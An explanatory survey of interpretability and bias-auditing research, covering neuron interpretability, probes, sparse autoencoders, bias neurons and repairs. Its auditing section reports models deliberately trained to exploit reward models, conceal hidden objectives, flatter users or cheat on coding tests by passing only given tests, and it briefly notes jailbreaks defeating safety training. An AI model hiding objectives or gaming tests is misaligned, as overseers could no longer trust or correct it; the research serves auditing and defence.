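Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition, but argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, misread it. For example, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's October 2026 report on the essay.

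Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these uses unrelated. In Inception v1, design flaws made the last layers even harder to interpret. When Cammarata trained an improved design of the same size on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

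For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project, which used an older model and weaker tools, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far the researcher looks into weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

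*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activated for both the Gospel of John and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The two subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

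Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons an explanation has to cover

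Interpretable neurons are useful only if an explanation can leave out most of the model's neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested whether this is possible on a 35-billion-parameter model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

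They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information, but a neuron that rarely activates can still produce many false alarms. If 1% of passages activate it, and the judging model correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the others, only about 16% of the passages it picks out will actually activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

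A 2.9% rise in average loss can also hide a large effect on a small part of the text. If the entire rise fell on 2% of the tokens, and those tokens had started with average loss, their loss would be nearly two and a half times as high. The researchers could have switched off neurons that matter for a rarely mentioned group.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%. In every family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

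| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Inspecting the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take more than three days at one neuron a second. The Goodfire figure also left out an expert that is active for every token. Including it raised the share of active neurons kept by the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. But inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs, not how easy they are to interpret, so the results do not contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function.

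Other critics consider the optimism premature. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neither judgment directly conflicts with the 90% figure, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small step towards knowing how a model reaches its decisions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the findings to carry over to commercial models, but notes that outsiders cannot check models whose designs are secret.

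Even if the 90% figure is right, an auditor of Qwen3-32B would face between 65,000 and 130,000 poles without an explanation, or 2% to 4% of the 3.3 million poles on its roughly 1.6 million neurons. Explaining a neuron also doesn't establish whether it makes the model biased. A model needs a neuron that responds to mentions of women to use pronouns correctly, but the same neuron would cause bias if it affected, say, a hiring score. An auditor has to test for that effect separately.

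Two of the largest research teams have meanwhile turned to narrower goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse engineering to specific safety problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully. Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical: models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to know why a model misbehaved in a particular case. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, but both now pursue safety work without it.

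## Searching a network's internals for a suspected bias

An auditor who suspects a particular bias has an easier task than someone trying to explain a whole network. The auditor can look for one property, such as an applicant's sex in a hiring model, and test whether it affects the output.

| Step | In the hiring model | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the suspicion | Women get lower scores than men with the same application | Where and how the model represents sex |
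| Find the representation | A classifier can tell the applicant's sex from the activations in one layer | Whether the score depends on that information |
| Intervene | Remove the information from the activations | Whether the edit damaged something else |
| Check the prediction | The gap between matched applications closes and other answers stay the same | Whether this also holds for other kinds of application |

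A network's activations carry a lot of information that never affects the score it gives an applicant. Finding the applicant's sex in them is therefore weak evidence of discrimination unless altering that information in the activations changes the score.

### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations while the network's parameters stay fixed. The auditor runs the network on examples whose property is known, records the activations h in one layer, and fits weights a and a constant a₀ so that

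ln(P(property present) / P(property absent)) = a · h + a₀

The auditor then tests the probe on new examples. High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property, but the network may not use that information. In the earlier example of a unit that detects a hospital's marker, a probe could identify the hospital perfectly even if the unit's outgoing parameter were zero and the marker had no effect on the pneumonia score.

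A probe can even succeed when the network has no separate representation of the property. Suppose a network trained on the pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai recognises pneumonia perfectly and represents nothing else. A probe for the hospital could predict "Mount Sinai" whenever there is pneumonia and "NIH" otherwise. It would be right for 81% of the images, compared with 73% for always predicting "NIH". Training a separate probe for each diagnosis avoids this problem.

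A probe's success may also depend on the mix of cases in its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. If most women in the training data are nurses, the auditor should test the probe on female engineers and male nurses.

### Looking for the property in a learned dictionary

Probes need labelled examples of the property, but sparse autoencoders, mentioned earlier, learn their dictionaries from unlabelled activations. A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder:

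z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z, which shows how active each dictionary item is. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ from the few that remain. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an optional penalty on active items, with strength α. Researchers then describe each item by looking at the texts that activate it most.

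Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether such dictionaries make better probes. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, they calculated

d_i = |average z_i when the answer is yes − average z_i when it is no|

They trained a probe on the dictionary items with the largest d_i and compared it with ordinary methods that used the raw activations. Adding the dictionary probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions and gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, the dictionary probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

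Google DeepMind's comparison on harmful requests, mentioned earlier, had a similar result in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect. A probe using a single dictionary item could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 items could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new requests, and training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

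Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that transfer better to new data, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the dictionary is complete. The objection is fair, but an auditor who has labelled examples of a suspected property should still start with an ordinary probe, which requires fewer resources and has performed better. Dictionaries may be more useful for suggesting what to look for. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as brackets at the end, though they think they could have found this without it.

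### When the label on a feature is unreliable

The items in a dictionary also depend on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations and changed only the seed. They paired the items of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For a dictionary of about 131,000 items on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In a smaller model, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of eight others, and some of these had clear, accurate descriptions.

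The unstable items may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the language model GPT-2. Most items reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable items changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable items also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the dictionaries divided up similar information in different ways.

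This is less reassuring for an auditor concerned about a small group, because unstable items were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, and an item for a rarely mentioned group could be among them. If one dictionary has no item for the group, the auditor should try other seeds or train a probe before concluding that the model does not represent it.

A clear description also doesn't prove that the network learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, dictionaries trained on networks with random parameters got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks.

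The description can also change with the texts used, as it did for the BERT neuron mentioned earlier. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and its top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

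Annotators looked at sets of the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction, which combines many neurons arbitrarily. They agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons and 27 of 33 sets for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four text collections.

A neuron that seems to represent women in job applications may respond to something else in medical notes, so an auditor should check its description on several kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain such differences partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore often neighbours with a common theme, even if the direction has no simple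 meaning.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether the network uses a property, the auditor changes the activations and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If v is the suspected direction, scaled to length 1, common interventions are

remove: h′ = h − (h · v)v

steer: h′ = h + αv

swap: h′ = h − (h · v)v + (h* · v)v

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the property. Swapping inserts the amount found in another input h*, such as the same job application with a man's name.

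A good probe is not enough to show that a network uses the direction the probe detects. Suppose the score is S = w · h. Removing the probe's direction v from h changes the score by −(h · v)(w · v). The probe measures only h · v, but the effect also depends on w · v, which describes how the network uses the direction. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the probe's reading h · v is 2.6. If w = (1, 0), removing v lowers the score from 3 to 1.44. If w = (0.8, −0.6), the reading is still 2.6, but removing v leaves the score at 1.8 because w · v = 0.

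An intervention can also change the output simply by disrupting the network. The auditor should therefore compare its effect with that of an edit of the same size in a random direction, and check that the network still performs well on unrelated tasks.

### Neurons that respond to stereotypes and neurons that cause them

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) compared a method based on reading with one based on effect. They studied three models in English, Chinese, Filipino and German, and covered seven kinds of bias, including gender, religion and age.

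The reading method recorded how often each neuron was active on stereotyped sentences of each kind and on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. It scaled these frequencies so that they added up to 1, which gives p_b for kind b, and calculated the entropy

−Σ_b p_b ln p_b

Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly for one kind of sentence. The researchers kept low-entropy neurons that responded strongly to stereotypes. These neurons may partly reflect differences in writing style, because the neutral sentences came from an encyclopedia.

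The other method measured each neuron's effect on the model's preference for a stereotyped answer. The model had to fill a blank, as in "[blank] are always too sensitive about things", and the researchers calculated the gap G between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". They then applied integrated gradients to the neuron's activation instead of to a pixel, with zero as the baseline, w as the actual value and m = 20 steps:

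effect = (w/m) Σ_k ∂G/∂w, evaluated at activation kw/m, for k = 1 to m

The researchers selected the 500 neurons with the highest totals.

They then set the selected neurons to zero and gave the models questions about two people whose descriptions did not contain the answer, so that "unknown" was correct. The bias score was

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share leaves out "unknown" answers. The table covers the 150 stereotypes that each model showed most strongly, with accuracy on general knowledge tests in the last column.

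| Model | Bias score, unchanged | Reading method's neurons off | Effect method's neurons off | General accuracy, unchanged and with effect method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

Neurons that respond to stereotyped text had much less influence on biased answers than neurons chosen for their effect. In German, switching off the neurons that respond to stereotyped text raised Llama's bias score from 0.21 to 0.30.

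Some of Llama's 85% reduction in bias score may come from damage to the model, since it also lost 10 points of general accuracy. A model that guessed at random would have a bias score of about zero, because it would choose each person equally often. The result for Olmo is more convincing, since its bias score fell by 26% and its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Gamboa and colleagues also traced Olmo's bias neurons through eight saved versions from its fine-tuning. The neurons' distribution across layers hardly changed, except that the peak at layer 31 declined slightly. The researchers infer that models learn how to encode bias mostly in pre-training. This is plausible, but they had no versions from pre-training to compare, and neurons can stay in the same layers while their effect changes. Thaler and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly changed how often an earlier Olmo model wrote about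 women.

### Finding a shortcut without labelling it

The auditor may not have a specific suspicion. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for shortcuts in an image classifier using only images with ordinary class labels. They cut the images into patches, collect the patches' activations in a table A, and approximate it as

A ≈ U Wᵀ

All the numbers in U and W are zero or positive. Each column of W is a concept, such as sea background, and U records how strongly each patch shows each concept.

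The method then looks at the classifier's mistakes. For each misclassified image, it changes the activations a in the direction that lowers the loss L, leaving the parameters fixed:

a′ = a − d ∇_a L

Here d is the step size. Suppose the classifier uses water as a cue for waterbirds. It will miss some waterbirds on land, and the correction for those will tend to add the water concept. It will also mistake some landbirds on water for waterbirds, and the correction for those will tend to remove the water concept. The correction should change features of the bird itself less consistently. A concept's bias score is the average of two net rates: how often the correction adds the concept to missed cases, and how often it removes the concept from false alarms. If these are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.7. The researchers treated any concept scoring above 0.55 as a likely shortcut.

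Removing the suspected concepts from the activations raised accuracy for the worst group on the bird pictures from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. For blond hair, with gender as the known shortcut, removing the suspected concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4%, but this result varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. On coloured digits, removing the suspected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the search. Accuracy probably fell because the network's concepts mixed colour with shape.

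The results on faces also show that what the method finds is hard to name. No suspected concept had a correlation above 0.4 with gender. One seemed to represent the length and shape of hair, which can stand in for gender. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, so an auditor of a very accurate classifier would first have to find images it misclassifies.

### Traces left by fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

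δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

They translated δ_j into the words it most resembled and also added a multiple of δ_j to the model's activations while it generated text. In a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and adding the multiple of δ_j made the model mention baking in unrelated answers.

The researchers applied this method to 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice. An AI agent that received the results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences through subliminal learning, and the agent identified this from the activation differences without prompting the model.

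To check that the models used these traces, Minder and colleagues also replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ_j with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the trace was helping the model predict those texts. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three models tested. The researchers therefore suspect overfitting, because every training example concerned the same subject and the model could lower its loss by keeping that subject constantly active.

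These models are easier to audit than most commercial ones. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no detectable trace. A gender bias picked up from varied web pages or conversations would probably be much harder to find this way.

### Auditing models with planted objectives

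In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in fine-tuning, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and had no training data, failed.

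Because only one team worked in the second condition, and it lacked two kinds of access at once, the exercise cannot show how much access to the training data helped. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative to the interpretability tools, and that the researchers had underestimated how easy it was to understand training data without such tools. An auditor with access to the fine-tuning data should therefore search that data before studying the activations.

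Human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so later benchmarks use AI agents as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

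| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Tools that used its internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points.

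Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in one case, a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator identified it in 1 of 16 attempts without them and in 8 of 16 with them, because active dictionary items about regulation suggested what to ask. With the best output-based tools, the investigator identified it in 15 of 16.

The investigator did not always draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The dictionary showed items about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the same tools better. They also warn that behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely,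 as a social bias learned from web text would.

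## Removing an inherited bias, after training or during it

Once an auditor has shown that a network relies on a shortcut, the developer must choose a repair. Some repairs need a group label for each example, some need a new training run, and some need only control over the model in use. The table compares four repairs on two tasks from earlier sections, recognising waterbirds (where the background is the shortcut) and recognising blond hair (where gender is the shortcut). The last two columns give worst-group accuracy. The standard training figures come from *Let Samples Speak* (2025), and Vitry and colleagues report the others.

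| Repair | Group labels needed | Retraining | Birds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | None | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Extra weight on mistakes (JTT) | Validation data | Whole network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Optimising for the worst-off group (Group DRO) | Training and validation data | Whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| New last layer (DFR) | Validation data | Last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
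| Suppressing suspected concepts | None | None | 63.8% | 53.8% |

The networks in the last row were weaker to begin with, scoring 45.9% and 43.4% before the repair. On birds, the repaired network is still worse than the standard one in the first row. Baselines vary a lot between studies, which makes their reported gains hard to compare. For example, Puli and colleagues' ordinary network reached 72.8% on hair colour, about 26 points above the figure here.

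### Changing how much each example counts

A developer who knows the groups can rebalance the data in three ways. Suppose group A has 9,800 training images and group B has 200. Subsetting keeps only 200 of A's images, upsampling draws each of B's images 49 times as often as each of A's, and upweighting multiplies B's losses by 49. The last two are equivalent on average. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the three is always best. When developers use these methods to balance classes, subsetting can badly hurt performance on the worst-off group in the bird task, and upsampling and upweighting can do the same in the hair-colour task.

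Just Train Twice (JTT) does not need group labels for the training data. The developer trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network relied on the background, many of its mistakes will be birds on the unusual background, so the extra weight goes to images where the shortcut fails. *Let Samples Speak* reports that JTT lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on birds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on hair colour. Any successful repair is likely to lower it somewhat, because the shortcut helps on test data with the same skew as the training data.

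Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g, and Group DRO chooses the parameters θ to make the largest of these losses as small as possible. In an earlier example, a change that greatly raised group B's loss counted as an improvement because B supplied only 2% of the data. If B is the group with the highest loss, the same change counts as worse under Group DRO. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight that grows while that group's loss is high, and minimises the weighted sum of the losses.

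Group DRO can still fail in a large network. Delzer and Bender explain that the network may memorise the few examples from a small group. The group's training loss then falls almost to zero while the network keeps using the shortcut on new cases.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using a small set with the same number of examples from each group. This assumes that the earlier layers already represent both the bird and the background, and that the last layer gives the background too much weight. The table suggests that the assumption often holds, since DFR did about as well as Group DRO. DFR also took far less computation.

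Earlier research had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining clearly helped only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Some methods that seem to need no group labels also balance the data indirectly. One weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct answer and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95.

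The rarest group limits the size of a balanced set. If a developer has only 10 photographs of blond men, a balanced set of four groups has 40 photographs, which is very few for training a last layer that may take 2,048 activations as input. Delzer and Bender compared repairs under this kind of scarcity and found that methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. The most consistent was the counterfactual method described earlier. Because it generates the missing combinations, it can work even when a group has no examples. The comparison may be unfair to Group DRO because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already biased, while developers normally use it from the start of training.

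### Erasing a direction from the activations

A developer who has located the cue in the activations can permanently subtract its direction v. This takes little computation, but it requires examples with and without the cue, or a method, such as Vitry and colleagues', that finds suspect concepts from the network's mistakes. Subtraction alone can make the network assign nearly every image to one class, because it learned to treat the cue as evidence for that class. Delzer and Bender therefore fine-tuned the later layers after the subtraction.

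Another method leaves the activations alone and penalises the network for responding to the cue:

L = L_CE + λ (∇_h S · v)²

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, S is the network's output score, h the activations, and λ the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term measures how much S would change if the activations moved slightly along v. Both methods depend on an accurate v. If v also carries part of the real signal, the repair damages that signal too.

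### Adding instructions or filters at use

A company can also leave the parameters unchanged and alter the model's inputs or outputs. This requires the least knowledge and computation, since the company only has to name the bias it wants to counter.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering in six language models that tend to switch to standard English when continuing text in this dialect. Steering risks making the model produce a caricature of the dialect. In a check for this, 5.1% of the steered continuations counted as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the unsteered ones.

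Two well-known products show the limits of such additions. Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. After years of failed repairs, Google switched off primate recognition, and Biderman and colleagues report that the product still cannot recognise a gorilla. The block prevents the insult but removes a useful function, and the network may still confuse the same images in ways that affect other labels.

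The image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", so OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures of chief executives show women, and the company adds "female" to 40% of the prompts. If the generator always follows the added word, the share of women rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%. But the company's software may not recognize "the person who runs the company" as a request for a chief executive, in which case the results will still show women only 10% of the time.

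### Repairs that hid the bias

Word embeddings, an older technique, represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A 2016 method calculated a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be gender-neutral. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", so the method appeared to have worked.

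In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had the strongest gender bias before the repair. They trained a classifier on the repaired embeddings of 1,000 of them to predict whether each word had originally leaned male or female. It correctly classified about 89% of the other 4,000, compared with 98% for the original embeddings. "Nurse" was no longer close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

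Subtracting a direction removes the average difference between two groups along that direction, but other differences can remain. Suppose that on some other axis, half the formerly female words have the value 1 and half have −1, while all the formerly male words have 0. The averages are equal, so a method that removes only average differences leaves this axis unchanged. But a classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly by using each value's distance from zero.

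Language models can similarly pass a test of bias, for example by rejecting sexist statements, and still make biased decisions. In 2025, Bai and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid open prejudice. They adapted a psychological test of implicit associations, asking the models to pair names or groups with words, such as male and female names with words for science and the home. They found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models often followed the same stereotypes when deciding between two people, such as who should get which job.

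### Checks to run after a repair

The first check is to train two new classifiers on the repaired activations, as in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). One predicts the sensitive attribute, which measures how much information about it has leaked through, and the other performs the original task, which measures how much useful information is left. At least one leakage test should be nonlinear, because of cases like the example above.

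Good accuracy for the worst-off group cannot replace this check. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that such accuracy does not prove that the earlier layers have stopped representing the shortcut, and DFR does not change those layers. The leftover information is harmless if the final answers don't depend on it, but if another team builds a new product on the same layers, that product could start using the shortcut again.

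The auditor should also repeat the matched tests on decisions the model will make in use, wording each test in several ways. If the company relies on an added instruction or filter, the auditor should run the tests with and without it. The difference shows how much the model's fairness depends on that instruction or filter.

A repair for bias about one group also needs testing for its effect on others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied four repairs, including prompting and changes to activations, to ten language models, and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind of bias often affected the others. Some repairs also severely damaged general language ability, though larger models were damaged less. General ability therefore needs testing too, as it did when switching off bias neurons lowered Llama's general accuracy by 10 points.

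Finally, a repair must be tested on cases that nobody used to choose it. Delzer and Bender found that having few minority examples in the validation data made the choice of settings unreliable. For example, a network that classifies 80% of a group correctly will get all of 10 validation images from that group right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce a network this accurate, about two will look perfect by chance.

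### Studying how a bias forms

Biderman and colleagues think the field relies too much on late fixes, and compare this to film-makers leaving mistakes for post-production. As evidence that such fixes are brittle, they cite research in which safety fine-tuning failed after further training on harmless data, or when users phrased a forbidden request in the past tense. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, and they propose three increasingly difficult abilities as signs of progress.

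- Predicting means forecasting a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it begins.
- Intervening means noticing that a training run is heading towards an unwanted property and redirecting it.
- Designing means choosing the property first and building a training procedure that reliably produces it.

Developers can predict a language model's average loss by training small models and extrapolating, but predictions about bias are much rougher. Hall and colleagues showed that classifiers amplify a skew mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class, and Marty and colleagues predicted the order in which networks switch between cues in simple images. Developers cannot use either result to predict how strongly a large language model will associate engineers with men.

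Some evidence suggests that intervening during training can reduce an inherited bias. In 2023, Biderman and other researchers repeated the last part of several language models' training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the resulting models gave less stereotyped answers on bias tests. But they had chosen the bias in advance, and it would be harder to notice an unexpected one during training and correct it in time.

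Changes to training design have worked best where someone identified the cause of the bias. When the risk model was trained to predict an index of cost and health instead of medical cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same risk score fell by 84%. Equalising pneumonia rates across both hospital systems meant that the X-ray detector could no longer improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. No comparable method exists for models that generate free-form text or images, and Biderman and colleagues describe fairness research as mostly diagnostic and further behind than research on memorisation.

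The results for DFR suggest that late repairs can work, because a new last layer did about as well as training the whole network for the worst-off group. However, DFR works only if someone has already identified the shortcut and labelled examples of it. The case for studying training is therefore strongest for biases that nobody has thought of. Biderman and colleagues accept that late safeguards are often necessary and want to supplement them. A hospital that buys a finished model can use only late safeguards, since it cannot change how the developer trained the model.

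### Building the explanation into the model

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read without a separate explanation. An explanation that agrees with a black-box model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and one that always agreed could replace the model.

Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. One example was a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. One of the rules predicted rearrest for all men aged 18 to 20. Making a model readable does not remove its bias, but a defendant could see this rule and challenge it.

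Short lists of rules suit tables of records better than text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built readable parts into a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. The team, at the company Guide Labs, first used other AI models to compile a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and mark where they occur in the training text. Just before the output, Steerling-8B splits its activations into three parts:

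h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible token y is a linear function of h, with weights W_y, so it splits in the same way:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the log-odds of "he" over "she" in a sentence about an engineer are 1.4, which is an 80% probability of "he" if these are the only options. If the concept "engineering" contributes 0.9 of this, removing it leaves 0.5, a 62% probability. This calculation is exact because the model computes its output by adding these same contributions.

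Training also rewards the model for detecting the right named concepts and penalises overlap between named and unnamed ones. Steerling-8B learns by filling in blanks in text, so an auditor can blank out a word to see its effect without giving the model an input unlike what it was trained on.

### What the built-in explanations cost and leave out

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. The other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so these figures don't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training.

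Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models of the same design with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. As computation increased, the loss fell at least as fast with the module as without it, so there was no sign of a growing penalty. The steeper fall with the module may be partly an artefact, because the large concept library was a heavy burden for the smallest models.

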